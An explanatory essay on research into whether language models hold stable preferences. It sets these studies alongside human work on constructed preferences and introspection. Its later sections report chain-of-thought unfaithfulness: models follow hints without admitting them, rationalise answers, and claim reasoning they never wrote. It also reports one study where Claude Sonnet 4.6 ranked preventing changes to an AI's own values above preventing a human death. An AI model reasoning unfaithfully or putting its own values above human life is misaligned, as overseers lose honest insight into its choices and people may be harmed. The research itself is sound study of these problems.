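People who have no view on a survey question will often answer it anyway, and a model that can only write "A" or "B" may likewise pick one without having a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as privacy and truthfulness, and added two options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were one of these two.

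A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference, so not all of these answers should be treated as non-attitudes. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the situation, and a person with definite views about particular cases might give a neutral answer too. Developers may also have trained some models to avoid taking sides.

Mahajan and colleagues also ranked the same 16 values by the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas that set values against each other. They compared this ranking with the one from the abstract questions using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

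When the models had to choose in both settings, the correlation varied widely between models. It generally rose when the researchers let models decline the abstract questions and ranked the values using only the preferences the models volunteered. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The volunteered preferences therefore carried over to other situations much better than the full set of forced ones. This fits Fischhoff's idea that people have settled answers to some questions and must work out others, but it doesn't show that models lack a settled answer whenever they answer neutrally.

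When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. But the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that very little remained to rank, so the low correlations aren't good evidence that the models lack values.

The researchers then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. Many models' choices, including those of the Claude models, matched the ranking less well than before, which should not have happened if the ranking described what already guided them. The added text may itself have disrupted the choices, but the result makes it doubtful that the models were choosing according to a list of 16 values in order of importance.

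### The same choice in a Reddit post and a school essay

A paraphrase leaves the task the same, so stability under paraphrasing is a fairly weak test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task by asking models to make a choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They compared the results with a neutral version with no writing task. The five models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

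In one experiment, the five models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether choices differed between the two contexts in each of ten pairs. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of the 300 tests.

To see whether rewording would do the same, the researchers ran further tests on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 tests (37%) on this model, compared with three of 30 (10%) for paraphrasing. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples tokens, had a significant effect in eight of 150 tests (5%). At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests would show an effect by chance alone, so temperature may have had no effect, but context clearly did, because chance can't account for a rate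 of 37%.

The researchers then repeated a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' study, with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, partly because the list included extremes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which models will rank far apart in any context. Rankings within narrower categories changed more, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

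Exchange rates between outcomes, meaning the ratios of their utilities, were even less stable. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2 when a model writes a news article, but the utilities are 4.2 and 1 when it writes a Reddit post. The order is the same, but the life is worth twice as much as the money in the article and 4.2 times as much in the Reddit post. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

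This number probably makes the instability look worse than it is. Taking the highest and lowest of five estimates always produces some gap, even if they differ only through sampling error. A typical comparison between two contexts gives a smaller factor of 1.55. The ratios also depend on the researchers' decision to set the utility of "no change" to zero, and they become very large when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

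Some shifts in ranking would matter whatever the scale. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or code above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the others, so a test of only the neutral version would have missed this.

The neutral version also did not seem to reveal a preference that the other contexts distorted. In the country experiment, all five models favoured richer countries more in the neutral version than on average. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the neutral version was the second most unusual context, after Reddit. A question with no stated context still has a form and a style, and a model may respond to these just as it responds to an instruction to write a school essay.

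But a model that writes a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would say. Similarly, a ghostwriter can write a politician's speech without changing her own vote. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user's expectations. Their results show that how a question is asked helps determine the answer, which is what Slovic meant by construction. They found the same general patterns when the models answered with a single token, so the context can have this effect without written reasoning.

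### One ordering or several?

A model might also have several stable rankings and use different ones at different times. Suppose it has three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and uses one at random each time someone asks. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same problem for groups of voters.

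In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether this could explain the inconsistencies that other researchers treat as noise. They gave four sets of 50 items to seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They also answered factual questions about the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers varied the wording and the order, and gave the options random labels.

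If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how badly the models broke this rule, and in nearly every case the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could produce. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers looked at only one wording and one order.

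They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. The probability that a model chooses item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σ πk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) × S(θik − θjk)].

Here πk is how often the model uses ranking k, and αk is how often it then picks at random. The θ values are the scores that ranking k gives the two items, and S turns the difference between them into a probability. The formula has the same form as the sum over chains of thought, with rankings in place of chains. A reasoning model might, for example, settle on one ranking in the opening sentences of one chain and on a different ranking in the next chain. But Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not how this happens inside them.

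In most cases, the mixture predicted choices the researchers had held back at least as well as a single ranking did. On the runaway car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, and it favored protecting children and pregnant women. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. That number is hard to interpret because the method allowed no more than five, and in simulations the method became less reliable when there really were five. Human answers to the same dilemmas also required more than one ranking. The main one, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma's, while another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. But the human data came from many people, so this doesn't mean that any one person had several rankings.

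Some models also seemed to have several rankings of facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in size among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A city's size is a matter of fact, so this disagreement isn't evidence of different values. Chawla and colleagues describe it as confusion about particular items. Confusion could also produce several rankings when the question is about people in the path of a car, so finding them is not enough to show that a model has several systems of values.

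In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture method found essentially one ranking, but the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking almost everywhere. Something other than noise or a mixture of rankings must therefore explain at least some of the violations. Chawla and colleagues mention that a chooser might compare different pairs on different features. A model might compare the athlete with the executive on social status, and the old woman with the athlete on age. It could then produce a cycle without having any complete ranking, because it would be constructing each answer from whatever features stood out. The evidence counts strongly against simple noise, but we can't tell from it how often the violations come from a mixture and how often from construction.

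### Turning reasoning on

If a model's preferences depend partly on which considerations it uses, reasoning could make them more consistent by bringing in considerations that a direct answer misses. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested several models with reasoning switched off and on. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. For example, a ladder could describe a recession at seven levels, from the most severe to the mildest. They checked the steps with another model and kept 100 ladders.

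The researchers compared every step of a ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other outcome, it should also prefer a mild one to that outcome, so its preference for the ladder statement should never fall as the statement improves. Each model produced 3,000 seven-point curves of this preference, and a curve failed if it dipped anywhere. The researchers also tested how many curves had a statistically reliable upward trend.

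| Model | Curves that never dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a reliable upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
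| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent by the main measure, and GLM-4.5 less consistent. The models understood the ladders, since they chose the better of two steps on the same ladder at least 94% of the time when comparing them directly, with or without reasoning. The inconsistencies appeared when they compared the steps with something else.

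The last two columns make the improvement harder to interpret. A model that always chooses the ladder statement, however bad the version, gets a flat curve at 100%. That curve passes the main test because it never dips, but it has no upward trend. If reasoning made a model's choices more decisive, more curves would become flat, so the first measure would rise and the second would fall, as they did in the five models that seemed to improve. Some of the gain may still be real, but part of it could come from models becoming less sensitive to the difference between a mild recession and a severe one.

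The prompts also differed. With reasoning on, Ajayi and colleagues told the model to take its time and reason through the question; otherwise, they asked for only a letter. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were recent at the time but now have successors.

Firmer choices don't necessarily come from settled preferences. Suppose a model leans towards whichever option is listed first, by 0.2 in log-odds when it answers directly and by 2.6 when it reasons. Between two equally good options, it would choose the first 55% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. Its choices would look much more decisive, but an option's position is no reason to prefer it, so the reasoning wouldn't have uncovered a preference. The model would resemble the survey respondent whose answers depended more on an earlier question when she sampled more considerations.

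Reasoning can also move a model's answers in a particular direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions to score models on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. With a chain of thought, the average scores rose most for hedonism (by 0.056) and achievement (by 0.047), and fell slightly for power (by 0.014). The paper summarises this as a shift towards self-enhancement and conservation (values such as tradition and security). That summary doesn't quite fit the fall in power, which is one of Schwartz's main self-enhancement values.

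They also measured how far a model's answers moved when the prompt described some pressure on it. With reasoning, the answers moved 10% to 14% less in response to economic circumstances, social norms and hierarchy, but 13% more in response to risk. The overall measure fell from 1.58 to 1.39, a drop of 12%, although the paper gives it as 8%. So with reasoning, these models were less sensitive to most contexts but were still affected by context. Two of the four models that the paper uses to illustrate the shifts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, are about three years old and were built before developers commonly trained models to reason at length.

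### Did the reasoning create the preference?

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out a structure the model already has. They argue that if reasoning constructed coherence, the gains should be largest where coherence is lowest. When they divided the ladders by subject, they found the opposite. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's share of consistent curves rose from 56% to 90% for ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for those about religion.

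This argument isn't convincing. The set contained one ladder about religion and four about life and species, so the comparison rests on very few statements. Among the three sizes of GPT-5.4, Nano gained the most, and it was the least coherent at the start. The premise is also doubtful, because construction need not work best where answers are least coherent. A model could easily build a consistent view about extinction, on which most of its training text agrees, but fail to build one about religion, on which that text conflicts.

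A change in a model's answer after it reasons doesn't show that reasoning created a preference, either. Suppose a model has to recommend one of two cities. It rates the first 8 for culture and 3 for affordability, and the second 4 for culture and 6 for affordability. When it answers directly, culture counts for 60% of the decision and affordability for 40%, so the first city wins by 6.0 to 4.8. When it reasons, culture counts for 30% and affordability for 70%, so the second city wins by 5.4 to 4.5. The model rates the cities the same way both times and changes only how much each rating counts. Similarly, people seem to give more weight to winnings when they price a bet than when they choose between bets.

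Whether the reasoning constructed a preference here depends on where the weights come from. If the model always gives affordability 70% when it reasons, the question determines the answer before the model writes anything, although a direct answer would have been different. If the weight depends on what the model writes, so that reasoning that starts with rents favours the second city and reasoning that starts with museums favours the first, then the reasoning has constructed the preference between the cities, but from ratings that already existed.

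Comparing the average with reasoning on to the average with it off can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to resample the chain of reasoning and see whether the choice changes with it. Trhlik and colleagues asked each question at least 20 times in every context and released the reasoning along with the choices, which is enough data for a first attempt. Replacing parts of a chain would then show whether the text caused the change.

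Trhlik and colleagues also examined when the model first states a choice in its reasoning. It did so around the middle of the text in the news context, and in the final third in the neutral and video blog contexts. A late statement doesn't necessarily mean that the model was still deciding, because its activations might have determined the choice well before the text stated it.

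## Do people know the reasons for their choices?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. People can usually say why they chose a job or a coat, and they tend to assume they know because they were there when they decided. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, a woman knows which coat she chose and what she was paying attention to, but she has to work out why she chose it, much as she would work out a stranger's reasons.

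### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result partly by accident, after trying without success to vary the smell of clothes on a display. Posing as a consumer survey, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

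That is less likely in another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

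When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the real effects. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, and for others, far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so these failures are not a fair sample of everyday self-knowledge. But they report that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

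### The explanation an observer would give

If people don't observe the causes of their choices, they must explain those choices some other way. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people judge which causes are plausible, using theories they mostly share with others in their culture. In one of their examples, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been at this one. An observer could also have asked why people enjoy parties, but couldn't have made that check.

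Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how they thought such details would affect someone's ratings.

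The researchers calculated the actual effect of each detail by comparing women who had read it with women who hadn't, then correlated these effects with the average reports.

| Rating | Correlation between participants' and observers' reports | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
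| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Everyone knows that good credentials are supposed to make a person seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were close to useless but still resembled the observers' predictions. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct explanation is no evidence of self-observation unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

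### The split-brain interpreter

Some patients with severe epilepsy have explained their actions even though they apparently had no way to know what caused them. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. After this surgery, each half sees mainly the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can speak.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel presumably went with the snow, but he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga later argued that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that produces a plausible story about whatever the person does.

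Few people have had this surgery, and researchers now disagree about how completely it divides what they see. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say, or show with either hand, what had appeared anywhere in their visual field, although they couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides. Other researchers suspect that one hemisphere was picking up cues from the other, such as small movements. The chicken-shed explanation is still a striking example of confabulation, and it shows that someone can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause. But the patient lacked information that people with intact brains normally have, so the case is little help in judging how often other people do this.

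### What counts as the cause?

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the main early criticism of Nisbett and Wilson. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, which made the claim hard to disprove. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they concluded that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

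The correlations in that study are uncertain because each is based on only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail in the file. With so few pairs, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the figures of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 can't establish that the reports were worthless.

The averages could also hide accurate reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the women like the applicant more, because it seemed human, and the other half like her less by the same amount, because it seemed careless. If every woman correctly reported how it affected her, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. Both would also be zero if the coffee had affected nobody and every woman had said so.

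Smith and Miller also criticised how Nisbett and Wilson defined a cause. An experiment shows what caused a difference between two groups, but a person explaining a choice is talking about one case. In the detergent experiment, 20% of the students who had learned the word pairs gave the expected answer, as did 10% of those who hadn't. So about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning "ocean–moon" would probably have said it anyway. A student whose mother used Tide may have been right about why it came to mind. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

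The stockings are harder to explain this way, because no pair was better than the others. But position could have influenced people's choices by affecting what they noticed. Perhaps they examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new one unless it seemed worse than the last. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position would then be only an indirect cause. A shopper who said she chose the last pair because it seemed the sheerest could be right about her reason, even though the pair was no sheerer than the others and she didn't know why it had seemed so.

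*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) questions the comparison with observers. Participants and observers may agree because they use the same theory, or because the participants know what influenced them and the observers guess correctly. Both groups explained the intelligence ratings accurately, which could happen either way. Shared mistakes are better evidence for a shared theory. The job applicant study may contain some, but it measured them with the same small set of numbers.

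Wilson himself wrote in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002) that the original argument had gone too far. The narrower claim, that people can sincerely give a plausible reason that did not cause their choice, has held up better.

### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought the problem lay mainly in what researchers had asked people to do. They distinguished concurrent reports, which people give while doing a task, from retrospective reports, which they give afterwards. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say aloud "thirty-six twenties, 720… four thirty-sixes, 144… 864". These numbers are already in her short-term memory, so she can report them without working out anything about herself. If a researcher later asks why she split up 24 and not 36, she may have no memory to consult, because she may never have considered splitting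 36.

Ericsson and Simon therefore predicted that people could accurately report the thoughts they had attended to, especially if asked at the time, but would have to guess about anything else. They argued that participants in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had to guess. In one study, a researcher told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed that was. They could not answer from memory, because they had not compared themselves with the other participants while deciding. In some of the other studies, researchers asked people what they would have done in a different situation, which they could not answer from memory either.

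Delay is a weaker part of Ericsson and Simon's explanation. They say that participants had probably forgotten the relevant thoughts before being questioned, but Nisbett and Wilson often questioned them within seconds.

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people leave things out, particularly steps that have become automatic. Neither side would expect a shopper to report the effect of an item's position if she had never thought about it.

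What people say while making a choice can match their behaviour very closely. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then placed each card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This may be because the rule described a decision they would have made in silence, or because saying it aloud committed them to following it.

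### Does talking change the thinking?

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did the same task silently. When people only said what they were already thinking, the average effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). When they had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions, they did better than people who worked silently. Both groups of talkers tended to take longer.

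An average effect of zero can hide effects on particular people or tasks, though. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) cites an experiment with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Older adults who thought aloud scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher than those who didn't, even though nobody had asked them for explanations. Younger adults showed no gain. The experimenters suspected that talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for that.

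Explaining has a more consistent effect, at least in education. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 results from studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves. The average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations, so a typical learner who received the prompts would outperform about 71% of learners who didn't. Explaining a proof to yourself, for example, can reveal a step you hadn't understood, which you can then work out.

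These results support Ericsson and Simon's distinction, although Ericsson co-wrote the main meta-analysis. Asking for an explanation gives a person something new to think about. In most of these studies, this helped because the task had a correct answer that people could reason towards in words. An explanation of personal taste can't be checked against a correct answer.

### Jams and college courses

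Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate different brands of strawberry jam. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters, with an average correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the students who simply rated the jams.

In the second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. One group analysed the reasons for their preferences, and another rated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler used evaluations by students who had already taken the courses as expert opinion, and both groups' choices matched it less closely than a control group's did. They think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while rating every feature made the courses seem more alike.

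Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of a good preference, because a student who enjoys a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and designed an experiment that used each person's own later satisfaction as the standard.

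### Choosing a poster to take home

In this experiment, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh. The others were a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. They were told this was just to organise their thoughts, and the experimenter threw the pages away unread. The other women wrote about their choice of university, subject and career.

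All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9. Those who had written about something else gave the paintings an average of 7.1 and the humorous posters 3.9. Those who had written their reasons gave them averages of 6.0 and 5.5, a much smaller difference.

The experimenter then offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while she chose. In the control group, 20 of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that had given reasons. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining these answers, the women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

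Before choosing, they had rated the poster they later took at least as highly as the control group had rated theirs, apart from the one woman in the control group who took a humorous poster. So their satisfaction seems to have fallen afterwards, rather than being lower from the start.

Wilson and colleagues suggest this happens because people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. A woman may like a Monet for its overall atmosphere, which is hard to describe. When she has to write down reasons, she notices that the painting's subject is dull and that a cat poster is funny. These reasons are easy to state and sound sensible, so she comes to prefer the poster. Once it is on her wall, she stops thinking about those reasons and judges it as she usually would.

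Suppose she gives the Monet 9 for atmosphere and 4 for subject, and the cat poster 4 for atmosphere and 8 for subject. If atmosphere normally counts for 80% of her judgment and subject for 20%, the Monet wins by 8.0 to 4.8. If writing reduces the weight of atmosphere to 40%, the cat poster wins by 6.4 to 6.0 and she takes it home. A few weeks later, when atmosphere counts for 80% again, she would rate the poster 4.8.

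The explanation predicts that people who know little about a subject will be the most susceptible, because the reasons they think of are less likely to agree with their feelings. Wilson and two other colleagues had found in 1989 that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

The women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting also seemed less satisfied than the control group. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that analysing reasons led people to choose the wrong poster, since the analysis should then have had little effect on these women's satisfaction. Some may have chosen the Monet when they would normally have preferred the Van Gogh, but the groups are too small to tell.

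Other researchers have found similar effects in different tasks. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported in 1999 that basketball fans predicted the results of games less accurately if they analysed their reasons first. Rebecca McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like a set of advertisements, but better at estimating quantities they could reason about, such as the length of a river. These experiments support the general idea, but they didn't repeat the jam and poster studies exactly, so they can't confirm how large the effects in those studies were.

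The later regret also matters to the debate over whether preferences are constructed. Writing reasons seems to have created a new preference that was real enough to determine which poster a woman took home. But if she later returned to her old way of judging posters, the written reasons had not replaced her underlying disposition. Simonson's idea of inherent preferences would explain this well. A researcher who asked for her reasons and then her rating would have recorded only the temporary preference.

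### Before the choice or after it

The shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it, so their explanations can't have caused it, however sincere they were. An explanation can still affect what a person does next, since people sometimes infer their views from what they have already said. The women in the poster experiment wrote their reasons before choosing, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random, so we can be fairly confident that the writing changed some of their choices.

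A reason written down before a choice can influence that choice even if it poorly describes the person's existing preference. "The subject is dull" may have had little to do with how a woman first reacted to the Monet, but writing it down could help put her off the painting.

Language models give reasons both before and after their answers. Gemini and DeepSeek argued for walking to the car wash only after recommending it, so those arguments can't have produced the recommendation. A chain of thought comes before the final answer, so it can change the answer, but it may not. Many of the women who wrote about the posters may have settled on the Monet at first glance, and a model's answer may likewise be determined before the chain of thought begins.

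## Is a model's answer fixed before it starts to reason?

Researchers first tested this by changing the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the change. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put worked multiple-choice examples before a question and rearranged the examples' options so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on the new question too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned position and gave other grounds for the wrong answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave other reasons for their choice of stockings.

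In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into some chains of reasoning and cut others off after each sentence to see what the model would answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest of the reasoning. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, but less in larger models, perhaps because the largest could answer more of the questions without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this trend came from a single family of models.

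### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, the researchers gave the models hints that pointed to wrong answers, and the models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

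These figures show that the reasoning was often incomplete, but they don't show when the models settled on their answers. A model might settle on the suggested option as it reads the hint, then write a justification. Or the hint might influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint, as the professor's remark did in Macar and colleagues' experiment.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in less than 2%. The model may discuss a harmful hint because it conflicts with what the model works out, while a helpful hint may only point to an answer it was already approaching.

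Which text researchers read also matters. Some models write private reasoning and then a separate reply to the user. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues (2026). The models acknowledged influential signals 87.5% of the time in their private reasoning but only 28.6% in the reply.

Hint tests work only if the hints change some answers. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made Anthropic's existing tests less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes this report but disputes that such tests have stopped working.

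### Rationalised answers without a planted hint

People rarely tell a model what a professor thinks, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalised answers to ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question separately, ten times. The correct answer was yes for exactly one question in each pair.

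In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

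The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the wrong answers matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Ambiguous questions can produce the same pattern, and the rates fell considerably when the researchers removed more of them.

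Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question makes the model lean towards one answer, which it then justifies. But the wording might also affect which facts the model recalls. For example, some models gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question. For the typical model with enough pairs to analyse, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, which differences in recall could explain. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Probes also detected some of this lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, although the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

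Even in the river example, the wording of the question determined only how likely each answer was and did not completely fix the answer. In a longer run of 200 trials, Gemini wrongly said no to the second question 63% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found cases where models answered hard maths problems correctly but gave reasoning that could not have established the answer. One problem asks for every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, though it had written no such examination. The model may have guessed the right answer or already known it.

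### Reading the answer from the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer in a model's activations before the model had written anything. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of two-choice question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a claim about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the reasoning.

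The researchers first let a model reason about 500 training questions and sorted them by its final answer. They then averaged the activations at the colon over the questions that ended in yes, did the same for those that ended in no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

This is a difference-of-means probe. Its direction, w, points from the average "no" activations to the average "yes" activations. The probe scores each of 500 new questions by how closely the activations at the colon line up with w. A high score predicts that the model will eventually answer yes.

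They measured the probe's accuracy by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model ended up answering yes than to a random question it ended up answering no. A probe that scores questions at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly has an AUC of 1.

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was much lower on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the most. Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each combination and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit it slightly to imply the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

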